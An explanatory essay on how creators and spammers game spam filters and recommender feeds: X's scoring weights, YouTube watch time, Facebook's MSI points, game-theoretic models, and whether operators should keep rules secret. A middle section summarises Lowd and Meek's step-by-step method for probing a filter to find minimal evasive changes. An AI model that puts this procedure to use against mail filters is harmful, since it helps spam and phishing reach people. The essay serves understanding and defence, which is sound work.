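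Google began using custom language models to handle reworded text in late 2023. It told OODA Loop that they are especially good at recognising messages with similar meanings. This extends Li and Vorobeychik's groups of interchangeable words to whole messages, and nobody has to list the substitutes. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits one such model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. The increase in reviews matters for retraining because a model can largely take over the labelling that Li and Vorobeychik considered too slow and costly.

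Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At those rates, up to about 14 million unwanted messages a day could still get through. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day.

In an outside test, Teesside University researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, but Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. These results don't necessarily contradict Google's figures. Most of the spam in Google's total is probably crude and comes from senders Google already knows, while a few dozen new messages lack the volume and user complaints that help filters detect a real campaign. A high overall block rate can therefore hide a low rate for new, well-written phishing, which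 does the most harm per message.

Neither source shows how much wanted mail the filters block. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of tracked mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. The figures come from Validity, which sells services to email marketers, and they don't separate newsletters that people wanted from those they didn't.

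Language models have done well as filters, but only in small tests. In the spear-phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. Even if all 381 had been wanted mail, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which is far too high for a service that handles billions of messages. Current models are much stronger, but a provider would need a much larger test to know how much wanted mail they would block.

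A better model may not help much with ordinary spam. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model on a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 machine-written variants. Both models detected phishing well without special training, although the results depended on whether they saw details such as the sender. They had trouble telling spam from valid mail. Phishing is dishonest whoever receives it, but whether a shop newsletter is spam depends on whether the recipient wants it. The text alone can't show this, so the filter also needs to know what each recipient has opened, ignored or reported before.

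## Choosing what a recommender rewards when creators respond

Recommender systems depend even more than spam filters on records of each person's past behavior. They predict how a viewer will react to each candidate post, combine the predictions into one score and show the posts that score highest. The operator decides how much each reaction counts, and creators who profit from reach have reason to make whatever draws the reactions that count most.

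### How a feed turns reactions into a score

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes the formula in the January 2026 version. For every post, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of many actions, some welcome (a like, a reply) and some not (a block, a report). The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

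score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

A later update included the weights. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of that code, the model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234, while each expected second of viewing adds 0.004. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, and rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, so these figures don't mean that one reply is worth ten likes.

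Suppose a feed has to choose between a clear guide to fixing a leaking tap and a post that asks "Which tap brand is the worst? Comment below!" The predictions here are invented, but the weights are X's:

| Prediction for one viewer | Weight | Repair guide | Comment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 0.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Replies | 5 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Copies the link | 20 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Seconds spent on it | 0.004 | 40 | 8 |
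| Score | | 0.445 | 0.522 |

The post that asks for comments scores higher, and most of its score comes from replies. X then adjusts the total, for instance multiplying it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, but that wouldn't change the order if the viewer followed neither author.

### When engagement misleads without gaming

The comment request would still rank higher if its author had never heard of ranking and just wanted to know about taps. In that case, engagement is a poor proxy because people reply for many reasons, including annoyance. This isn't adversarial Goodhart, because the failure would remain even if no creator knew the metric or gained from it.

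Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far engagement ranking differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

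Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were shown, the engagement feed did slightly better overall, by 0.06, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, but engagement was a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and was misleading for political tweets.

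Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by these stated preferences. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. The test had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it couldn't show what a platform might find by re-ranking all the tweets available to it.

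Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them.

Neither study measured how creators respond. Milli and colleagues point out that people may have learned to write tweets that the engagement-ranked feed rewards, which would change the chronological feed too. If so, comparing the two feeds understates the full effect of engagement ranking.

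### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks. Misleading thumbnails worked well because viewers had to click on a video before they could see what was in it. The company replaced views with watch time on 15 March 2012, as Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes. It extended the change to search that October, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

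Suppose 1,000 people see each of two video thumbnails. 200 people click the first and leave after ten seconds, while 80 click the second and stay for four minutes. The first video gets more views, but the second gets more watch time, 320 minutes to 33.

Views fell sharply after the change, and some creators called YouTube to say that something was broken. Business Insider reported that average watch time had risen to four minutes by May, from one minute a year earlier. YouTube had just started selecting for watch time, so the rise is weak evidence that viewers were better off. In a blog post on 6 September, YouTube nevertheless treated longer watching as a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they’ve found".

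According to the same post, some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. Either tactic makes sense for a creator who has to guess the formula. For example, a four-minute recipe video that everyone finishes would have 100% retention but collect only four minutes per viewer, while an eleven-minute version that people abandon after 60% would collect 6.6 minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because it was ranking videos by how much they added to a whole viewing session.

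YouTube didn't say how many creators had done this, and some of the shorter videos may simply have been better. The post does show that creators changed their work because of the metric, which viewing figures alone couldn't show. Critics later said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By April 2019 YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time" but hadn't decided how it would work, according to Fortune (2019).

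### Facebook demotes requests for comments, then rewards comments

In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017), Facebook announced in December 2017 that it would demote an obvious form of gaming, posts that goad people into reacting, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model that recognises this engagement bait. After a few weeks' notice, pages that used it repeatedly would lose more reach. Posts asking for advice, donations or help finding a missing child were exempt.

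Facebook extended the rule to comments in November 2018 and to video soundtracks in January 2019. This is what one would expect if creators moved the bait to places the model didn't check, although Facebook gave no reason for the extensions.

In the month it announced the demotion, Facebook was also finishing a formula that gave comments far more weight. According to an internal note reported by CNN, staff put together the first version in just over a month. Facebook told CNN that it had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. According to internal documents, Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

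Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the internal points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The points were then multiplied by factors that depended on how well the people knew each other. Without these multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes and 3 significant comments would earn 290 points, while a provocative post with 20 likes and 40 such comments would earn 1,220. Its author doesn't have to ask for comments, so the rule against engagement bait wouldn't apply.

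Creators noticed what Facebook's new algorithm rewarded. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team said the new algorithm was the reason. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works".

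These accounts are better evidence of adversarial Goodhart than a feed full of angry posts would be. A feed can become angrier just because the algorithm selects angrier posts from an unchanged supply, whereas the parties said they had changed what they wrote. But the accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, and there is no comparison group. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, and a party might prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise over 15 months in the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise.

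The change had some of the intended effects. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and the decline in comments slowed. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. A 2019 report, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarises, found that the change had pushed up divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

Among other repairs, Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that the system expected to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health topics, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to an internal memo he wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was judging a repair to the metric by how it affected MSI,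 the metric itself, which fits Goodhart's remark that authorities like to meet their own targets.

### A game between clickbait and quality

The Facebook record can't show what creators would have made under a different rule. Models can at least give predictions for that. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator make one item and choose both its quality, *q*, and its amount of gaming tricks, *g*, such as a sensational headline. Their simplest example has three formulas:

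creator's cost = *q* + γ*g*

engagement = *q* + *g*

viewer's gain = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It is at least 0 and less than 1, so getting engagement through tricks always takes less effort than getting it through quality. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is *t*, and α is what a viewer gets from an item made with no effort. The platform shows each viewer the item with the highest engagement, excluding any that would leave the viewer worse off than not watching. The creator of that item gets a payoff of 1.

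A creator trying to win adds tricks until the viewer gains nothing from watching. Beyond that point, each extra trick needs extra quality to keep the viewer watching, so the two rise together. No creator can settle on a fixed level of effort, because a rival could win by doing slightly more. In the model's equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing only their own plan, each creator therefore chooses a level of effort at random. With two creators, an item's chance of winning equals its cost, so both make zero profit on average.

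With two creators, *t* = 1 and α = 0.5, the formulas give these averages for the item that the viewer sees:

| Ranking rule | Quality | Engagement | Viewer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks at half price (γ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Viewers do worse under engagement ranking than under random selection, even though they see better content. Under random selection, creators put in no effort, so viewers get a plain item without tricks. Under engagement ranking, the harm from tricks cancels all the value viewers get from the content. Immorlica and colleagues prove that viewers do worse whenever they are alike and α is above zero. If α is zero or less, viewers gain nothing under either rule.

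While γ is below 1, making tricks harder also lowers quality, because winning is worth at most 1 and the effort creators put into tricks can't go into quality. A crackdown that leaves γ below 1 can therefore be worse than none. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that an operator might do well to make gaming easier, for example by publishing its metric, but their result covers only γ below 1. If γ rises above 1 in this example, quality becomes the easier way to get engagement, so creators drop the tricks and the outcome is the same as under quality ranking.

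The results change when viewers differ in how many tricks they tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N distinct groups of viewers in which the average quality watched is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with two thirds under quality ranking. Each creator aims at one group, can expect to win only about 1/N of the audience, and so invests less. With enough groups, engagement ranking produces less engagement than quality ranking, so even a platform that cared only about advertising revenue could lose money by using it. This never happens when viewers are alike. In some cases with two groups, viewers do better under engagement ranking than under random selection, so the order in the table does not always hold.

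Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in Twitter data that Milli and colleagues had collected. They measured tricks by the author's anger and quality by the tweet's likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor evidence for the model because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so angry tweets might get more likes without being any better.

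The most important assumption is probably that viewers can judge an item before they watch it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait works because viewers can't do this. If they discover the quality only after clicking, an item made entirely of tricks can win, and viewers could end up worse off than the model predicts.

### Which audience creators serve

Creators also decide whom to make things for. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) studies this as an *exposure game*, in which each creator wants as large a share as possible of what viewers see. Every item and every viewer has a position in a space of topics and styles, and the closer the two are, the better the match. A creator's share of one viewer's attention is:

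share = exp(own match/τ) / the sum of exp(match/τ) over all creators

The *temperature*, τ, controls how strongly the feed favours the best match. If one item has a match of 1 and its only rival has 0.5, the first gets over 99% of the exposure at τ = 0.1 but 62% at τ = 1. In equilibrium, no creator can gain exposure by changing their content while the others keep theirs the same.

Suppose 70 of 100 viewers want football and 30 want gardening, and τ is close to zero. If two creators both make football videos, each gets 50 viewers, because the gardening fans have nothing better to watch. A creator who switched to gardening would get only 30, so neither switches. With three football creators, each gets 33 viewers, so again none of them switches. A creator gains by switching to gardening only when there are four, because each then gets 25 viewers from football.

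A higher temperature can undo even that. At τ = 1, with a match of 1 for the right topic and 0 for the wrong one, the gardening creator's exposure falls to about 22, so the creator would get more exposure by going back to football. A feed that matches people less precisely can discourage creators from serving minority interests.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) shows that the creators' reward also matters. If creators gain only from viewers who want what they see, three football creators split 70 football viewers and get about 23 each, so one of them will switch to gardening to get its 30 viewers. When creators compete for engagement, the feed shows each viewer K items (more than one), and viewers' choices are slightly random, the best possible total viewer welfare is at most 1 + O(1/log K) times the total in the worst equilibrium. The possible loss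 therefore shrinks slowly as K grows.

This makes engagement look like a good reward, whereas *Clickbait vs. Quality* makes it look like a bad one. They differ because, in the model of competition over topics, people engage more with what serves them better, and creators have no tricks for inflating engagement. An operator benefits from rewarding engagement only to the extent that it counts actions that tricks don't inflate.

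### Mass-produced AI content and payment

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to upload many items and rely on the feed to promote the few that attract viewers. Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views. A video that costs $50 to make needs 25,000 views to break even, but one generated for 50 cents needs only 250. For the same $50, a channel can upload a hundred generated videos and still profit if ninety-nine get no views, as long as the other gets more than 25,000.

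By late 2025 such videos had spread widely. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that contained nothing but low-quality AI video. When Kapwing opened a new account, 104 of the first 500 short videos in the feed were AI-generated. A regular viewer's feed could look different, since a new account has no viewing history on which to base recommendations.

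The formulas in *Clickbait vs. Quality* suggest what happens when more creators compete for the same viewer. Even if the feed ranks by true quality, each creator has less chance of winning and so invests less:

| Number of creators | Average quality of all items | Average quality of the item shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Most of the supply becomes nearly worthless, but ranking protects viewers from much of the decline. How much it protects them depends on how well the score tracks quality. The model gives each creator a single item, so it doesn't cover a channel that uploads hundreds of items and keeps copying its own hits.

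Platforms have responded partly by restricting who gets paid. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its rule against paying for repetitious material already covered mass-produced videos, and renamed it the "inauthentic content" rule. The rule governs which channels can share in advertising revenue and doesn't forbid the use of AI. That month, Facebook said accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work would lose reach and, for a time, access to its payment schemes. In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote that the company was building on its defences against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. These announcements don't show how much such content declined as a result.

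Changing the payment terms is a sensible remedy where the payment created the incentive. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) treats creators' rewards as something the platform can design. The platform can pay the same for every view, or pay in proportion to how much the viewer benefits. Paying for benefit would make the hundred cheap videos unprofitable if viewers got little from them, but the platform would again need a proxy for the benefit. Payment rules also wouldn't influence someone who uploads videos to sell supplements or win votes.

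### Surveys, negative signals and caps

A platform can ask some viewers whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the weighted prediction to the score. Suppose 60% of viewers would say yes to the tap repair guide and 30% to the comment request. With a weight of 0.5, the survey term adds 0.30 to the guide's score and 0.15 to the request's. The guide then ranks higher, with a score of 0.745 against 0.672.

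Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even sparse, noisy feedback about quality might be worth using, including for an operator that only wants engagement. But sparseness is a serious limitation. If a platform surveys one view in a thousand and a tenth of those viewers respond, a post with 10,000 views gets one answer. The post's score then depends mainly on what the model has learned from other posts, so creators can gain by copying the look of posts that people rate highly. They can also ask for good ratings, much as they ask for likes. The re-ranking experiment by Milli and colleagues showed that even honest answers can favour posts that attack the other side.

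Negative signals, such as reports or clicks on "not interested", are reactions that creators don't want. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the large weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave them, because users could improve their feeds by showing what they disliked. In the tap example, a predicted report rate of 2 in 10,000 would lower the comment request's score to 0.475, still above the guide's, but a rate of 4 in 10,000 would lower it to 0.428, below the guide's. With a weight this large, the ranking can depend on a difference in probability that is very hard to estimate.

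A negative signal also misses posts that please their viewers but insult somebody else. Rivals can report posts they want to suppress. X's formula limits this by using the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, rather than subtracting something for each report received. JOPR adds that coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or other parts of the system.

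Operators can also lower the weight of an action that turns out to be a poor sign of value. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes, including the angry face, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each, after finding that users didn't like seeing the posts that drew anger. The clickbait model offers a rough guide to the size of cut needed. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, creators will give them up only when the feed discounts more than half of the engagement that tricks bring. If tricks take no effort, the feed has to discount all of it.

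Caps limit how much a creator can gain from any one signal. If replies could add no more than 0.2 to a score, the comment request would fall to 0.272, well below the guide. But the cap would also lower the score of a sincere post from someone whose kitchen is flooding and who needs a lot of replies quickly. Facebook's exemption for people seeking help deals with this problem if its model can distinguish real requests from imitations.

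X instead discounts repeated posts by the same author. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in a viewer's feed by 0.625, the third by about 0.44 and the fourth by 0.34, down to a minimum of 0.25. Ten posts from one account that would otherwise score the same therefore have a combined score of about four times that of a single post. VentureBeat advised businesses to space out their announcements, and also to have employees engage with each one in its first ten minutes, "to artificially spike the velocity signal". Spacing out posts is what the discount should encourage, but having employees engage with them games a signal that the discount doesn't affect. Ten accounts with one post each also avoid the discount, so a limit per author does little against mass-produced content unless new accounts are hard to get.

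## Deciding what to keep secret

Caps, discounts and penalties work better when people don't know exactly where they start. Operators therefore often hide parts of their scoring rule from the people it scores, a practice researchers call opacity. But secrecy also keeps information from honest people, and it tends to become less effective over time. Operators have to decide separately whether to hide each part of the system, because hiding a weight has very different effects from hiding the goal.

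### What an operator can hide

| What the operator hides | What this makes harder for an adversary | Who else loses information |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as useful pages | Very little, since gaming aims at the score | Honest creators, who don't know what to make |
| The signals, such as links or replies | Choosing which feature to fake | Site owners who could fix a real fault, such as a slow page |
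| The weights | Working out which fake brings the most for its cost | Researchers who want to know what the ranking favours |
| The threshold | Faking just enough and no more | Wrongly blocked senders, who can't tell how close they were |
| The timing of changes | Telling which change defeated a trick | Site owners, who can't tell whether a drop came from their own edits |

The operator also chooses who can see what it keeps secret from others. It can show a regulator ranking weights that it hides from site owners, and it can hide its spam signals from most of its own staff. Google publishes the guidelines it gives to the people who rate its search results. These describe the kind of page it wants to rank well, but Google keeps the weights of its ranking signals secret.

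### The case for secrecy

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of an employer who doesn't tell employees its evaluation metrics. The earlier pass-mark example shows why this can work. Acceptance was worth 1 and each faked point reduced that value by 0.5, so a published mark of 7 let in everyone with a real score of 5 or more, instead of only those with 7 or more.

Suppose the operator keeps the mark secret, and entrants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 9. Faking a point now raises an entrant's chance of passing by at most 25 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 0.25, but faking the point costs 0.5, so nobody fakes and exactly the right entrants pass.

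Secrecy fails once entrants can closely estimate the pass mark. If they compare results and narrow it down to between 6.5 and 7.5, everyone between 5.5 and 7.5 finds it worthwhile to fake a score of 7.5. Then 45% of entrants pass instead of 30%. Even entrants at 7.2, who would have passed anyway, fake points to be safe.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) sets out when secrecy is likely to help. People must understand the goal, or they will have nothing to aim at. For example, students who know the subject of an exam but not the questions have a reason to study the whole subject. The metric must also be hard to guess. Secrecy makes most sense when the operator has looked for ways to game the metric and found some that are hard to remove. It can also be useful when the operator only wants to measure something and doesn't need to share the results.

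Manheim warns that a metric becomes less secret as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. This happens faster when the metric has to give feedback repeatedly or in real time. Managers who know the metric can also compromise its secrecy if their own evaluation depends on the results, or if participants can persuade them to cheat. Manheim therefore finds secret metrics more helpful when the operator uses them once and then changes them, as teachers do with exam questions. Choosing the metric only after people have acted has a similar effect. Secrecy is much harder for search engines and spam filters than for teachers, because they apply nearly the same rule to huge numbers of cases every day and the people they score can see the results.

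### Learning a filter by testing it

A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek worked out how much this reveals about a filter that adds up word weights. They assume the spammer can test any message, knows which features the filter might use, and starts with one blocked message and one delivered message. The spammer only needs to learn enough about the filter to get the sales pitch delivered with as few changes as possible.

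Their method starts from the delivered message and works back towards the spam:

1. List every word on which the two messages differ, and treat each difference as a change to the spam.
2. Undo the changes one at a time, and leave each one undone if the filter still delivers the message.
3. Try replacing any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and keep the swap if the filter still delivers the message.
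4. Repeat until neither kind of step shortens the list.

Lowd and Meek prove that the result has at most twice as many changes as the best disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the third step would have found a swap. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of words, even though deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete.

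They tried the method on filters trained on the Hotmail messages described earlier. The simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list, and they ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. These are the medians for two of the lists:

| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Changes needed | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
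| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the shortest possible length, and none was more than 50% longer. These figures exclude 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the search couldn't find a first word that changed the classification. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually solve this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

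Sending ten thousand test messages from one account at 100 a day would take more than three months, and the provider would probably retrain the filter many times in that period. But a spammer can spread the tests over many accounts, and the word lists in Lowd and Meek's other study took only a few thousand tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to defeat the current filter would help against later ones. Providers therefore probably protect a filter more by limiting tests and retraining it often than by hiding its weights.

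### Learning a rule by watching it

Lowd and Meek also asked what an adversary could learn without sending any tests. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if an operator can learn a rule efficiently, an adversary who sees enough of the rule's decisions can learn it too.

Their theorem concerns a class of possible rules, H, such as all filters that add up word weights. H is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can get close to the best rule in H from a manageable number of labelled examples, whatever kind of examples they are. The operator trains on messages labelled as spam or wanted, and gets a rule ĥ. The adversary collects messages x from the same source, together with the operator's decisions ĥ(x), and runs the same kind of algorithm on them. For any ε and δ above zero, the adversary can obtain a copy, h, such that

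P(h(x) ≠ ĥ(x)) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

and the number of examples this takes grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Copying a rule can be easier than finding it, because the adversary's problem always has a perfect solution in H, which is ĥ itself. The operator's problem may not have one, since there may be no set of word weights that separates all spam from all wanted mail. Under the standard bounds of learning theory, cutting the error tenfold takes roughly ten times as many examples when a perfect rule exists, and a hundred times as many when one may not.

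Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron emails with naive Bayes and a support vector machine, another standard learning method. The results broadly matched the theorem for both methods. They were stronger for the support vector machine, largely because it is more effective for both the adversary and the operator.

The theorem assumes that the rule stays fixed, that the adversary knows what class it belongs to, and that the adversary can see everything the rule uses. The last assumption is false for large mail providers, because an outsider can see a message's words but not how often other recipients have reported its sender. The theorem also guarantees the copy's accuracy only on ordinary mail. If disguised messages make up less than 1% of mail, a copy could be wrong about all of them and still be 99% accurate. Vorobeychik and Li also show that mixing several rules at random makes the copy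 less accurate.

When these assumptions do hold, secrecy only delays the adversary. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates an agent who has a list of candidate decision trees and updates its beliefs about which one is in use after each decision it observes. If the decisions distinguish the trees, the operator's accuracy should eventually approach its level under full disclosure.

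### The price of opacity

It might seem that an operator can only benefit when people have an inaccurate copy of its rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this is wrong. They consider an operator who designs a rule f on the assumption that people will game it, but doesn't publish it. People respond to their best guess, f̂, instead:

price of opacity = error when people respond to f̂ − error when people respond to f

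The pass-mark example shows how a small mistake in the guess can cause a large error for the operator. A mark of 9 worked perfectly when everyone knew it, because all entrants at 7 or above, and no others, could reach it.

| Actual mark | Mark that entrants believe in | Who passes, by true quality | Entrants wrongly accepted or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 7 to 10 | none |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 to 10 | 20% |
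| 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 10 | 5% |
| 7 | 7 | 5 to 10 | 20% |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7 to 10 | none |

If entrants believe the mark is 8.5, those between 6.5 and 8.5 fake up to exactly 8.5, and all of them fail. The guess and the real mark give different results only for scores from 8.5 to 9, which covers 5% of entrants before anyone fakes. But faking moves many more people into that range, so the operator wrongly rejects 20% of entrants. A guess of 8.99 would do just as much harm. Guessing too high does less, so cautious entrants who add a margin to their guess would reduce the harm.

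If the actual mark is 7, secrecy helps the operator. That mark makes no allowance for gaming, so publishing it lets unqualified entrants with true scores from 5 to 7 game their way in. If the mark is secret and they wrongly believe that 6.5 is enough, they fail, which corrects the operator's mistake of setting the mark too low.

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy changes results only for people whom the open rule would accept and the secret one rejects. It raises the error rate if most of these people are qualified and lowers it if most are not. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the error rate must rise if these people's share of the population is more than twice the open rule's error rate, because secrecy can't correct more errors than the open rule made.

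One study tested the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other requests and their results, then changed details such as the amount requested. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and by about 4 even when each had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have approved.

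Applicants with few contacts suffered most. In a version that used the platform's real social network, one applicant would have got a loan if she had left her details alone. Almost all her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the rule badly, changed her details and was refused too.

The applicants' responses in the experiment were simulated, and "qualified" meant that Prosper had given the request a credit grade of B or better, not that the borrower repaid the loan. The operator also did not try to predict how applicants would guess. Ghalme and colleagues show that an operator who could predict this could train a rule that accounts for it, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

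Keeping a rule secret may hurt the operator even more if the rule changes often. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, where each version has γ times the weight of the one that replaced it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the operator's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same.

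These are worst cases for an operator who never randomises, in a setting where some fixed rule would make no mistakes. The second multiplier can also appear under a public rule if people who have no chance of passing change their features anyway.

### Whether the price applies to spam

Many loan applicants are qualified, but under a strict rule some of them have to adjust their details to get a loan they deserve. Spam filtering is different because most people who send wanted mail have never thought about the filter. If only spammers adapt to the filter, every message that secrecy stops is spam that would otherwise have got through, so the price of opacity can't be positive.

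In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for decisions based on a single score, where the pass mark is at least as high as the true standard. Revealing nothing about the mark never causes more wrong acceptances than publishing it, but publishing it causes the fewest wrong rejections.

For a mail provider, a wrong acceptance delivers spam and a wrong rejection blocks a wanted message. Suppose a wrong rejection is ten times as bad as a wrong acceptance, as in one of Dalvi and colleagues' settings. If secrecy stops 100 extra spam messages, it is worthwhile only if it blocks fewer than 10 extra wanted messages.

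The wanted messages most at risk come from businesses and charities that send mail in bulk, because these senders do adapt to filters. Gmail tells them how to authenticate their mail and what rate of spam reports to stay below, but it doesn't publish how its content filter works. This division is sensible because an honest charity can easily follow an authentication rule once it knows about it, whereas a list of suspicious phrases would mostly help spammers.

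Web search falls somewhere between loans and spam. Many owners of good sites work on their rankings, so the loan results are a reasonable argument against hiding what a good site should do, but a much weaker one for telling link farms how Google detects them.

### Telling people part of the rule

Operators can also reveal part of a rule. In Cohen and colleagues' model, the operator names a set of possible rules that must include the real one. Suppose the operator in the pass-mark example can't change its mark from 8, and entrants think it could be anywhere from 5 to 10:

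- If the operator publishes the mark, everyone from 6 upwards passes, and it wrongly accepts 10% of entrants.
- If it says nothing, nobody fakes. It wrongly rejects the 10% between 7 and 8.
- If it says only that the mark is between 8 and 9, entrants aim for 9 to be safe. This is worthwhile only for those from 7 upwards, so the right people pass.

An operator who could move the mark would get the same result by publishing a mark of 9. Withholding information works better than any public mark only in some cases, such as when the scale doesn't go high enough. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, scores run evenly from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and people will fake up to one point to be accepted. Even if the operator publishes the highest possible mark, 2, everyone above 1 fakes up to it and is accepted, so the operator gets 45% of cases wrong.

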